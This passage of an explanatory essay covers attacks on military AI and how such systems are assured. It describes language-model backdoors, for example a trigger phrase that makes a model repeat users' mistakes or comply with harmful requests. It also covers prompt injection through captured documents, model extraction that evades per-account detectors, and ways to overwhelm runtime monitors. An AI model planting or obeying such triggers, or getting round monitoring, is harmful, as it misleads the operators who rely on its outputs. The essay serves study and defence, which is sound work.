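For a clean example $t$ is 0, so training on clean examples never changes the weight. In a real network, however, the trigger shares its parameters with everything else, so clean training should slowly remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues observed this in another test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German.

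Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. Their backdoors also produced gibberish, which is easy to teach, and Anthropic acknowledged that the number of poisoned documents needed might not stay constant for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. However, Souly and colleagues also got an existing 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, by poisoning the data used for fine-tuning, a later stage of its training. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

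Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out. The attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first, and defenders can then inspect the data and the finished model. But they still have to recognise the poison. Gibberish in a training document is easy to spot, but an image of a truck with a small mark on its roof, labelled "no vehicle", looks like an ordinary labelling mistake.

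### Backdoors and why tests miss them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An adversary can plant one by poisoning the training data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple example in which a language model learns to answer factual questions correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of the training examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger" and the target answer agrees with the user's mistake. After training, the model still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, but it nearly always repeats the user's mistake when the question begins with that phrase.

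Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor because they don't contain the phrase. Suppose the aircraft's classifier ignores any truck with one particular six-by-six pattern of black and white squares on its roof. There are $2^{36}$ such patterns, or about 69 billion, so testers who try them at random are very unlikely to find the right one. Trying a pattern close to the right one may not reveal the backdoor either, since the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly behaved normally when given similar triggers.

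The check for the pattern is spread over many parameters rather than written in a line of code, so designers who can't explain what those parameters do can't tell that some of them have a second purpose.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical test can find. The attacker trains the model, as a dishonest contractor could, and keeps a secret key. The key lets them alter any input slightly so that the model gives the answer they want.

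One kind of backdoor works for any classifier. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, which computers use to confirm who sent a message, and triggers the backdoor by hiding a valid signature in tiny changes to the input. Someone who can run the model but not look inside it would have to break the signature scheme to find even one input on which its output differs from that of the model without the check. An inspector who could see the parameters might notice the added check.

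The other version withstands that inspection too. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but secretly chooses the random numbers that training starts from. Write $h$ for an honestly trained model, $\tilde h$ for one with a backdoor, and $T$ for any test that finishes in a reasonable time. Even if the test has access to all the parameters and training data, the difference

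$$\big|\Pr[T(h)\text{ passes}]-\Pr[T(\tilde h)\text{ passes}]\big|$$

is too small to be of use. A test that passes honest models will pass the others almost equally often.

This stronger result covers only two simple kinds of model, those built on random features and networks with a single hidden layer. It also assumes, as much of modern encryption does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved the same for the deep networks that recognise trucks, and the theorem doesn't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor. But it does rule out any general guarantee that inspecting a finished model carefully enough will reveal a backdoor.

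For the simple models, the government could choose the random numbers and check that the contractor used them. That works if the contractor only supplies computing power, but a contractor that also designs the training, as the aircraft's contractor does, has many more places to hide something.

Another option is to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that this is sometimes possible, depending on the true rule that the model is supposed to learn. The idea is easiest to see if that rule is linear. To get the answer for a suspicious input $x$, pick a random input $r$ and use

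$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

If $r$ is drawn at random from a suitable range, $x+r$ and $r$ are each completely random inputs, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. A model that is wrong on 1% of random inputs would then give a wrong result at most 2% of the time, even when $x$ contains the trigger. But nobody knows a comparable rule for recognising trucks, and adding a random picture to a photograph only produces noise.

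Attackers who can only poison the labels have less power than a dishonest trainer. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a model trained on poisoned data has learned the trigger rule from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could repeat the training and get the same rule, so poisoned labels can't hide a rule the way encryption hides a key. The defender first has to get those examples, perhaps from a red team or after an attack, and the argument doesn't help anyone discover that a backdoor exists.

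### Searching models for backdoors

The largest public effort to find backdoors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main methods the programme's teams used. The first looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it works much less well on large networks, where a backdoor changes too little to stand out. The second works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that triggers the backdoor. It was probably more successful, but it takes far more computing.

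Neither method was easy to adapt from images to text. The teams could weaken backdoors but could not be sure that a model was free of them, and removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still an unsolved problem.

Researchers have also found natural trojans, their term for unplanned shortcuts such as a classifier's reliance on dust clouds. An opponent who discovers the shortcut can use it as they would a planted trigger, for example by driving slowly or wetting the road to keep the dust down. An inspector who finds such a weakness may therefore be unable to tell whether it is sabotage or an accident.

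Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and consider the older detection methods obsolete for them. That may be too pessimistic for simple triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned language models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The scanner mainly looks for fixed phrases, and Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

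One method of detecting backdoors works partly by letting a model write freely, in the hope that it will reproduce memorised pieces of the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by a meaning (an obsession with a fictional series) rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

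Studies of models' internal workings have produced mixed results, mostly using harmless triggers that make a model switch languages. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that the trigger partly uses the same components that normally control the output language, so defenders might know where to look. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that simple detectors still classified the model's internal state as English through the middle layers, even though the model was about to write French. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal patterns identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the model's behaviour. In all these studies, the researchers already knew the trigger, which an inspector would not.

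### Copying a model by asking it questions

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs, records the answers and trains a copy on them. The attacker needs to be able to query the model but doesn't need its file. An attacker who could read the exact score of the linear model with 10,000 inputs could work out every weight in 10,001 queries by changing one input at a time. Copying a neural network takes more work, and the copy is only approximate. It may still be good enough for the attacker to design adversarial examples in private and use them only when they matter.

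One defence is to watch for users whose questions follow an unusual statistical pattern. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested a well-known detector of this kind in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, presented at a military communications conference that May. Several of them work for the German branch of Thales, a defence company. When one simulated user sent all the questions, the detector caught 46% of them and raised no false alarms. When the attacker spread the same questions over 400 accounts, it caught none, because no account sent enough questions for the detector to judge.

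Pooling the questions from all accounts raised the detection rate to 83%. The attacker then hid the questions among normal traffic, which made up 99% of the total. The detector still flagged nearly all the attacker's questions, but only about one alarm in 100 was right, the same rate as if it had flagged everything.

The study had a military motive, but its target was a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and it measured detection, not the quality of the stolen copy. The results are good evidence against judging each account separately, but they don't show that someone could copy a military model this easily.

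Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that future defences should measure how much each question reveals about the model. This is difficult because designers would need to know which inputs are close to the points where the model changes its answer, and they mostly don't know this for a large network.

### Instructions hidden in text

Suppose the ground station uses a language model to summarise captured documents and propose the next day's patrol route. An opponent could leave behind a document containing an instruction to the model, such as to omit a certain valley from the summary. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no access to the model or its training data, only a way to get text into the model's input.

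An attacker's orders in a document can work because the model receives the document and the operator's instructions as one long sequence of text. Database programmers had a similar problem with attackers who typed commands into forms, and largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation. Training makes it more likely to follow the operator and ignore orders in documents, but does not give it a rule that anyone can check.

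Engineers can't identify the part of the model that determines whether it treats a sentence as an order, so they can only test many phrasings and count how often the model follows them. An opponent can write one they haven't tested. A filter that searches documents for hidden orders is usually another trained model with similar weaknesses.

A more dependable defence is to isolate the model, as seL4 isolates programs, so that a hidden order can't directly change the aircraft's waypoints. The opponent could still corrupt the summary, and an officer who relied on it might leave the valley unpatrolled.

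Hidden text can also set off a backdoor. Anthropic gives the example of someone who puts a trigger phrase on a web page so that a poisoned model becomes useless whenever it retrieves that page.

### How ordinary flaws give access to the model

The National Academies consider ordinary cyber access the most likely route to an AI component. An attacker with that access may not need clever mathematics. Smith and colleagues list simpler options, such as replacing the saved model file, altering the data or changing the threshold at which the system acts. If an attacker raised the aircraft's threshold from 0.8 to 0.999, the classifier would work as before, but the mission computer would report almost nothing.

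Ordinary flaws also make attacks on the model itself easier, as these examples for the aircraft show.

| Ordinary flaw | What the attacker gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weak password on the contractor's labelling server | Training pictures and labels | Poisoning |
| Unpatched maintenance laptop | The model file | Exact calculation of adversarial examples, or a replacement model |
| Unencrypted radio downlink | The classifier's markings | Testing disguises on the road and seeing which ones work |
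| Memory error in the camera software | The picture before the classifier sees it | Tiny pixel changes that paint could not produce |

The access described in the last row removes the main practical limit on the linear attack. An opponent on the road has to work with paint, but an attacker inside the camera software can add 0.01 to exactly the right pixels. The pictures that reach the ground station would still look normal, so an analyst who checked them would see a truck but no reason for the classifier to have missed it.

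Conventional defences can close some of these openings. The contractor can sign the model file and the settings so that the mission computer rejects altered versions. But a signature proves only that nobody changed the file after it was signed. If the training data had already been poisoned, the computer would accept the signed model with the backdoor in it.

### Would an opponent bother?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories. Souly and colleagues poisoned models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves, and TrojAI's teams searched models its testers had prepared. Neither documents an attack on a military model in service, and few if any such attacks have been publicly confirmed.

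In 2023 the National Academies gave sceptics more support, finding that most research assumed unimpeded access to the model, which the normal protections on deployed Air Force systems should prevent. They added that standard test data poorly represent operational conditions. The argument about access holds only if the protections work, and in GAO's review testers took control of weapon systems using guessed and default passwords. The National Academies also noted that camouflage and attacks transferred from another model don't require access to the target model.

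DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which began in 2025, aims to address the lack of realistic tests by building a red team to attack AI in battlefield systems under operational conditions. Such tests could show which laboratory attacks still work against a moving vehicle with a real sensor and a trained crew.

Cheaper methods may also be good enough. Building a plywood decoy truck requires no knowledge of the classifier, and the decoy may also fool human analysts. Jamming the radio link stops the aircraft's reports, whatever the classifier detects. For a single ambush, an opponent would probably choose one of these methods.

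An attack on the model makes more sense for a government preparing for a war. Every aircraft of the same type may carry the same parameters, so a pattern that works on one should work on the others until the next update, which can be months away. The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that no attacks have occurred than it would be for jamming, because operators can easily tell when they are being jammed but not when the model has missed a truck. If a patrol missed a convoy, the aircraft's engineers might blame the light, and they would have no reliable way to check whether someone had caused the error.

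## How is a defence system with a learned component assured?

An official must decide whether the surveillance aircraft may fly, even though nobody can rule out a hidden flaw in its software or a successful attack on its classifier. The official relies on an assurance case, which gives evidence for each claim. Engineers can build most of the case for the ordinary software from code reviews, proofs and tests, but for the classifier they depend mainly on trials. Although there are many trials, they support a narrower claim than a reader might expect from so many.

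### The claim

The claim that the aircraft is secure and reliable is too vague to support with evidence. Suppose the contractor instead makes two narrower claims. The first is that only the ground station can change the patrol route. The second is that, in approved conditions, the classifier misses fewer than one in 100 of the vehicles the aircraft passes over.

Engineers can turn the claim about the route into a specification, because they can define a valid signature exactly and trace every path by which a waypoint reaches the flight-control computer. The claim about vehicles depends on what counts as a vehicle, which the contractor's labels leave partly open. The assurance case therefore needs written labelling rules and a record of how often the labellers disagreed. It also needs a limit on false alarms, since a classifier that marked everything as a vehicle would never miss one.

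### Operating conditions

A system's operating conditions are the places, weather, sensors, targets and opponents for which it is approved. Engineers can often enforce such limits in ordinary software. If they designed the radio software for messages of up to 1,000 bytes, one line of code can reject anything longer.

For the classifier, planners might list these conditions:

- Weather: clear, overcast, rain, fog or snow
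- Terrain: paved road, dirt road, farmland or forest
- Altitude: 100, 300 or 600 metres
- Target: moving, parked in the open, partly behind trees or under netting

This gives $5\times4\times3\times4=240$ combinations. But the list is a guess about which differences matter to the classifier, and nobody can check it by reading the parameters. "Fog" covers everything from light haze to fog that hides the road. The list also leaves out the time of day, and adding day, dusk and night would triple the combinations to 720.

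### Hazards and attackers

In a hazard analysis, engineers ask what could go wrong and what harm would follow. They can trace a failed motion sensor through the flight-control code to the control surface it affects. They can also list the harm that the classifier's errors could cause. A missed convoy could lead to an ambush, and commanders might fire on a bus that the classifier marked as a military vehicle. But the engineers can't work out which scenes would produce those errors.

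How much error is tolerable depends on how people use the output. Browne and Bailey suggest asking whether a system with a 5% error rate controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. On the surveillance aircraft, the same error rate would become more dangerous, even with no change to the software, if analysts stopped checking the pictures before commanders acted on the markings.

Engineers also have to state in the assurance case which attackers they considered. For the ordinary software, these include anyone with a transmitter or access to the maintenance laptop. For the classifier, they also include anyone who can alter the scene, the training pictures or the model file. Engineers can assume that nobody has tampered with the training data, but the work on undetectable backdoors shows that this may be hard to confirm by inspecting the finished model.

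### Evidence about the ordinary software

The methods of the HACMS trial can support the claim about the route. A proof can show that the kernel isolates the classifier from the software that sends waypoints. Testers can send forged commands, fuzz the picture decoder and check the records of who held the encryption keys.

Some of this evidence also helps support the claim about vehicles. If the mission computer accepts only a signed model file, the classifier used in flight is the one that testers examined. If the camera software is also sound, the classifier receives the real pictures, but it may still fail to recognise the trucks in them.

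### Evidence about the data and the model

An assessor would want to know where the training pictures came from, how many there are for each of the 240 combinations, and whether any test pictures came from the same flights as the training pictures. A buyer may have trouble finding this out. A GAO review of how federal agencies buy AI lists concerns that vendors may train models on flawed data and that performance may degrade over time. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about a different GAO review, reports an Air Force complaint about a lack of transparency in the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models.

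Browne and Bailey recommend checking that contracts cover AI performance and data rights, so that the military doesn't end up with an opaque model it can't update or inspect. Even complete records describe only what went into training, so testers have to run the classifier to find out how it behaves.

### 72,000 trials

Let a trial be one pass over a vehicle, and a failure a pass in which the classifier never marks it. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show this for every combination, testers need

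$$240\times300=72{,}000$$

trials, all without a failure. The trials must also be independent, so 300 pictures of one truck from a single pass count for little more than one trial. If each test flight gave ten independent passes, the testers would need 7,200 flights, which would take almost five years at four flights a day.

They could instead run 300 trials in total, in the mix of conditions they expect on patrol. That would put a 1% upper bound on the average failure rate, but the trials could miss a combination in which the classifier always fails. Suppose it misses every truck under netting in a foggy forest when the aircraft is at 600 metres. If all 240 combinations are equally common, this adds about 0.4 percentage points to the average failure rate, and there is a 29% chance that none of the 300 trials includes that combination.

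A compromise is to test every pair of conditions, such as fog with netting or snow with forest, but not every combination of four. About 20 well-chosen combinations, or 6,000 trials, are enough to cover every pair. This approach assumes that no failure depends on three or four conditions together. With readable code, a reviewer might be able to justify this assumption by showing that the program handles altitude and weather separately, but nobody can show this from the classifier's parameters.

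The full plan is too strict in one way. A classifier that misses only one vehicle in 1,000 in every combination is ten times better than the claim requires, but it would still fail at least once in about 62 of the 240 combinations. A realistic plan would therefore allow some failures and require more trials. With one failure allowed, a combination needs 473 trials for the same 1% limit.

In another way the plan is too lenient, because its 95% confidence applies to each combination separately. If the classifier's true failure rate were exactly 1% everywhere, about 12 of the 240 combinations would pass by luck. To have 95% confidence in all 240 limits at once, testers would need about 844 failure-free trials for each combination, or roughly 203,000 in total.

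### Retraining and the choices of an opponent

The trials test one frozen set of parameters. Retraining may change every parameter, and D'Amour and colleagues found that models with similar test scores can behave differently in other conditions. The count of failure-free trials therefore restarts at zero for the new version, even if the contractor retrained the classifier only to improve its performance in snow.

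If testers saved all the recorded pictures, they can run the new version on them in a few hours without flying again. The results are useful only if the camera is the same and the developers have not used the pictures to improve the model. Once the developers have retrained the classifier to correct its failures on those pictures, good results on them no longer show how it will do on others. The government could prevent this by keeping the test pictures from the contractor, but the contractor would still learn a little about them from each report of a failed combination.

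Testing each combination separately offers some protection against an opponent. If the limit holds in fog, the opponent gains little by moving trucks on foggy mornings. But the opponent can also choose details within a combination, such as the netting pattern. Suppose one pattern in 1,000 hides a truck completely, and the testers pick patterns at random. The failure rate in their trials is then 0.1%, well below the limit. An opponent who finds that pattern and puts it on every truck raises the failure rate to 100%.

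To cover the opponent's choice, testers would need evidence that no available pattern works, and more random trials would provide very little of it.

### Monitoring in use

Ordinary software often leaves a record when something goes wrong. A program crashes, or the flight-control computer logs a command with a bad signature. But when the classifier misses a truck, the log looks the same as it would for an empty road.

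Analysts could look for missed vehicles by checking a random sample of pictures. If one picture in 1,000 contains a vehicle and the classifier's miss rate has risen to 5%, only one picture in 20,000 contains a missed vehicle. The analysts would have to check about 60,000 pictures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

It takes less work for the unit to drive its own trucks along the patrol road and count how many the classifier marks. With 300 passes, the unit could check the 1% limit again in that week's weather and terrain. The test would show whether a dirty lens or a change of season had made the classifier less accurate, but it would show the effect of a new kind of enemy netting only if the unit had captured some to put on its trucks.

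### Conditions for reapproval

An approval should state which changes would end it. The table shows how differently the same change can affect the two kinds of evidence, assuming the proof of isolation holds.

| Change | Evidence on the ordinary software | Evidence on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fix to the radio software | Repeat the work on that component | Still valid |
| Retrained classifier | Still valid | Repeat all 72,000 trials, on saved pictures if possible |
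| New camera | Check the new camera software | Collect new pictures and repeat all trials |
| New type of terrain | Still valid | Add 60 combinations, or 18,000 trials |
| New enemy netting | Still valid | Add 60 combinations, or 18,000 trials |

Military hardware and AI models change at very different speeds, which *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, calls the "lifecycle paradox". Mechanical parts may stay the same for decades, while AI models may need updates within hours. One remedy the paper proposes is incremental certification, in which assessors reuse earlier evidence for whatever has not changed. This is still a plan, with demonstration projects proposed for 2027 to 2029. It suits ordinary software that engineers have divided into isolated parts, but not a retrained network, because retraining may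 leave no part unchanged.

### Proofs about neural networks

Proof is the obvious way to reduce the number of trials. For neural networks, the best-known early example was ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers had replaced a very large table of advice with 45 small networks. Each took five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scored five options, such as turning left or carrying on. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used a tool called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks, including that a network never advises carrying on when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the uncrewed one. They also found an input for which a network violated a different property.

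A tiny example shows how such proofs work. Suppose a change in lighting is represented by a number $x$ between −1 and 1, and it lowers the truck's score by

$$\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$$

The classifier still marks the truck if the score falls by no more than 1.5. The simplest method takes the worst case of each term separately. Each term can be as high as 1, so this only shows that the score falls by at most 2, which isn't enough for a proof. But the two terms are never positive together. If $x$ is positive, the second term is zero, and if $x$ is negative, the first term is zero. The score therefore falls by at most 1 in either case, which proves the property.

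Each unit in a network can create such a split, so a network with $k$ units may have $2^k$ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units. Verification tools therefore need ways to rule out most cases without examining them. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is so hard that a method that is fast for all networks is unlikely to exist.

The tools have improved, and by 2025 the best could prove some properties of image networks with millions of parameters, compared with about 13,000 in one ACAS Xu network. The difficulty of a proof depends on how large a change in the input it has to cover, as well as on the size of the network. A typical proof shows that changing the pixels of one particular picture, each by no more than a small amount, will not alter the network's answer.

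Such a proof shows that an attacker inside the camera software can't change how the network classifies that picture by making tiny changes to its pixels. It doesn't cover the same truck from another angle or under a net. The ACAS Xu networks were smaller, and they were also easier to specify because their inputs were distances, angles and speeds. An engineer can define "straight ahead" in those terms, but nobody can define a truck in terms of the pixels in a photograph, and larger or faster tools would not change that.

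### Red teams

Unlike random trials, a red team can choose its inputs as an opponent would. For the aircraft, the government could give the team the model file, a budget for paint and netting, and a few weeks on a test range. If the team hides a truck, it has refuted the claim for that disguise and given engineers a specific weakness to work on.

If the team finds nothing, the official can't calculate a failure rate from that, because there is no formula for how hard an attack is to think of. The official can judge the result better by knowing what the team had access to and how much it spent. A week of failed attempts with the model file is stronger evidence of security than a week without it. An assessor could also ask the team to attack a version in which the engineers have planted a weakness. If the team misses it, its failure to find others isn't reassuring.

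### A simple monitor with a fallback

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a component during use and switches to a safer alternative when something looks wrong. It works best where engineers can define "wrong" simply. If the aircraft's route planner relied on the classifier, a monitor could check that each new waypoint lay inside the patrol area and left enough fuel to return. If a waypoint failed either check, the aircraft would go back to its fixed route. Engineers could verify both the monitor and the fixed route, so that the aircraft would stay inside the area even if the planner behaved unexpectedly.

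A monitor can't check the classifier's answers in the same way, because it would have to determine whether there was a truck. It can only look for indirect signs of trouble, such as low contrast, an overheated sensor or a picture unlike those used in training. When it finds one, the system falls back to sending the pictures to an analyst without the classifier's markings.

A monitor that detects 90% of the pictures in which the classifier misses a vehicle would reduce undetected misses from 1% to 0.1%. That estimate holds only if the monitor does equally well on the pictures the opponent chooses. If the monitor is another network trained on the same pictures, netting that hides a truck from the classifier may look normal to the monitor.

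The monitor's false alarms also add to analysts' work. On a patrol with 10,000 pictures, a monitor that wrongly rejects 2% would send an analyst 200 pictures that didn't need review. An opponent could use smoke or bright lights to increase that number until the analyst could no longer keep up. The hazard analysis should therefore include the analysts' workload.

### Restricting the operating conditions

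The official can also approve the aircraft for fewer conditions. Limiting it to clear or overcast weather, paved or dirt roads, one altitude, and vehicles that are moving or parked in the open leaves eight combinations, which take 2,400 trials to test instead of 72,000.

Some of these restrictions are easy to enforce. The aircraft can measure its altitude, and a forecaster can cancel a flight in fog. But the aircraft can't tell whether the vehicles below are in the open, because a truck that the classifier misses under netting doesn't appear in the aircraft's reports. Commanders would have to read "no vehicle" as "no vehicle in the open", and remember this when they planned a convoy.

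Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that human control over a military AI system requires a thorough understanding of its operating boundaries, which comes from development, testing and training. A narrow approval protects people only if the operators know what it excludes. The restrictions also make the aircraft less useful, and an opponent who learns of them can wait for excluded conditions, such as fog.

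### Rules in the United States

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it would apply to an armed version of the aircraft but not to the unarmed one. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt, which random trials leave out. It sets no maximum failure rate or required number of trials.

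Some of that wording may be out of date. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. The scope of the rules is also in dispute. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is has created a "critical gap".

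The Pentagon has also changed its guidance on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, unpublished doctrine that it approved in April 2026 says that a human starts the action in current systems, and describes future systems in which AI starts it and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The difference between starting an action and monitoring it matters for assurance because a human who monitors a system has to notice its mistakes. An analyst who sees only the pictures that the classifier marked will never notice a truck it missed.

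In 2025 the Pentagon published two more detailed guides, one on testing AI-enabled systems during development and one on applying its cybersecurity risk process to AI. The second came out in July, two months before the department announced a replacement for its Risk Management Framework. Guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" has been in force since 8 September 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). It covers programmers who use AI to write software, which is a separate problem because reviewers can still read the resulting code.

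### Rules in Britain and NATO

British rules have a wider scope. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers AI throughout defence, so it would apply to an unarmed surveillance aircraft. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations and requires teams to manage its risks throughout a system's life. British defence projects have also long had to produce safety cases, a form of assurance case, in which a contractor would have to defend its claims about a classifier.

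NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The reliability principle calls for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, and another principle covers explainability and traceability. Member states are responsible for putting the principles into practice.

These rules establish who is responsible and what kinds of evidence they should seek. The people who run each programme must set the difficult numbers themselves, such as a 1% failure rate in each of 240 combinations. This is partly sensible, because a translation tool and a missile need different limits, but it also means that a programme can follow the rules and still do very little testing.

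Browne and Bailey propose five gates to make such decisions more consistent. A system would have to meet a minimum standard for each of alignment with commanders' intentions, confidence justified by tests, governance, data and the readiness of its human users. They accept that complete confidence is impossible and that an AI component may need thousands of simulated missions. The gates would at least prevent a good test score from making up for untrained operators. But somebody would still have to set the standard for each gate, and Browne and Bailey acknowledge that what counts as "aligned" enough is partly a value judgement.

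### GAO's review of October 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how far the Pentagon applies its own principles. A 2021 memorandum set out six "Responsible AI" tenets, and a 2022 plan divided the work of applying them into 64 tasks. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer provides policy and guidance, while the services and agencies must carry out most of it.

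GAO surveyed ten of those organisations about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
| Did any requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
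| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three didn't know |

A good hazard analysis always finds some risks, so the four offices that had found none may be more worrying than the six that had identified some. That depends on whether the four had looked, which the answers don't show.

The answers about requirements are a clearer problem. If no requirement in a target-recognition project reflects the tenets, its testers have nothing to measure the result against. This doesn't prove that the projects violated the tenets, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some were at an early stage. She also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a copy of an NPR story.

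The three officials who didn't know about monitoring left that step unresolved, and the rest of an assurance case depends on it once conditions change. Without monitoring, nobody would learn that the classifier's 72,000 trials no longer represented conditions on the road below it.

The ten projects are a small part of the 378 the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. GAO cautioned that its sample can't represent them all. The survey took place between June and August 2025, so it doesn't measure the effect of the Pentagon's newer strategy, though GAO updated its project descriptions to March 2026.

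That strategy, from January 2026, calls for an "AI first" force and sets new deadlines for AI development. It also requires models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. Defence Secretary Hegseth said that month that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". His argument has some force, because an opponent who fields a useful system first gains an advantage that no assurance case can offset. But he assumes that commanders know roughly how imperfect a system is, and they would need tests and monitoring to find out.

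The office meant to help programmes with this work had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, and did not expect to fill the rest while the department was restructuring it. By April, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were still unfinished. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four organisations told GAO that they had problems in that time which collaboration could have eased. The independent test office also faced cuts.

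GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. By 22 October it had carried out neither, a GAO representative told NPR.

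## Would better explanations make military systems more secure?

Trials can show how often the surveillance aircraft's classifier fails but little about why, and people disagree about how much that matters. Some argue that armed forces shouldn't use opaque systems for grave decisions, because commanders, lawyers and investigators need reasons. Others think users mainly need to predict what a system will do, and that they learn this better from training with it than from explanations. One could also argue that a good enough test record makes explanation unnecessary.

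Whether better explanations make a military system more secure depends largely on who receives them. An engineer may have weeks to check whether an explanation is right, while an analyst on duty may have seconds. An opponent who intercepts the explanation can also use it.

### The case for requiring reasons

A commander who attacks a vehicle because a classifier marked it may later have to justify the attack. The classifier's score of 0.9 is a poor justification if nobody knows what produced it. The philosopher Nathan Wood writes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, both treat explainability as relevant to the use of AI weapons. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022) describes similar interest in Britain and Sweden. A British policy paper from 2022 made ways of understanding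 a system an explicit part of the system's design. The Swedish Defence Research Agency began research in 2020 partly to help soldiers understand how an AI system works.

Asking for reasons is sensible, but software that produces explanations may not provide them. Some saliency maps look convincing even though they hardly depend on the model, so a contractor could satisfy a rule requiring "explainable" systems by adding a map that a commander can't rely on. Cynthia Rudin proposes using models simple enough to read instead. These avoid the problem, but nobody knows how to build one that recognises trucks in photographs. A strict rule against opaque models would therefore keep image classifiers out of targeting.

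People would then make those decisions, and people are opaque too, as Wood points out. But investigators can question a person. Two analysts also rarely make exactly the same mistakes, while every aircraft of one type may carry the same model parameters and so miss the same truck.

### Predictability without explanation

Wood thinks people expect too much of explanations, though he doesn't oppose them. Many autonomous weapons have worked for decades with little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the signals of radar stations, and a ship's close-in defence system judges threats mainly by speed and heading. Crews can predict what these weapons will do, so further explanation adds little. He also considers opacity acceptable where mistakes about the target are unlikely, as in close-range fights between jet fighters. That is plausible at close range, but in his main example of a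 disaster, a ship's crew mistook an airliner for a fighter.

If an opaque weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. Engineers could prepare explanations in advance, but they can't know which angles, temperatures and lighting the weapon will encounter, so their list would either be too long to use or leave out cases that matter.

A supervisor has a different problem, lack of time. A short explanation may omit the factor that is about to cause a mistake, and a full one may take too long to read. Wood repeats Rudin's example of two heat maps showing the evidence a classifier found in a picture of a dog. One map is for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. An operator who accepted the first map as a justification would have equal reason to accept the second.

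Wood also fears that explanations could harm teamwork between people and machines. Commanders might assume that anyone with general training can supervise any explainable system, and cut the time crews spend learning a particular one. Explainability could also become a "check box" that helps a system win approval even if nobody can predict its behaviour. These are reasonable warnings about institutions, but he does not measure how often either problem occurs.

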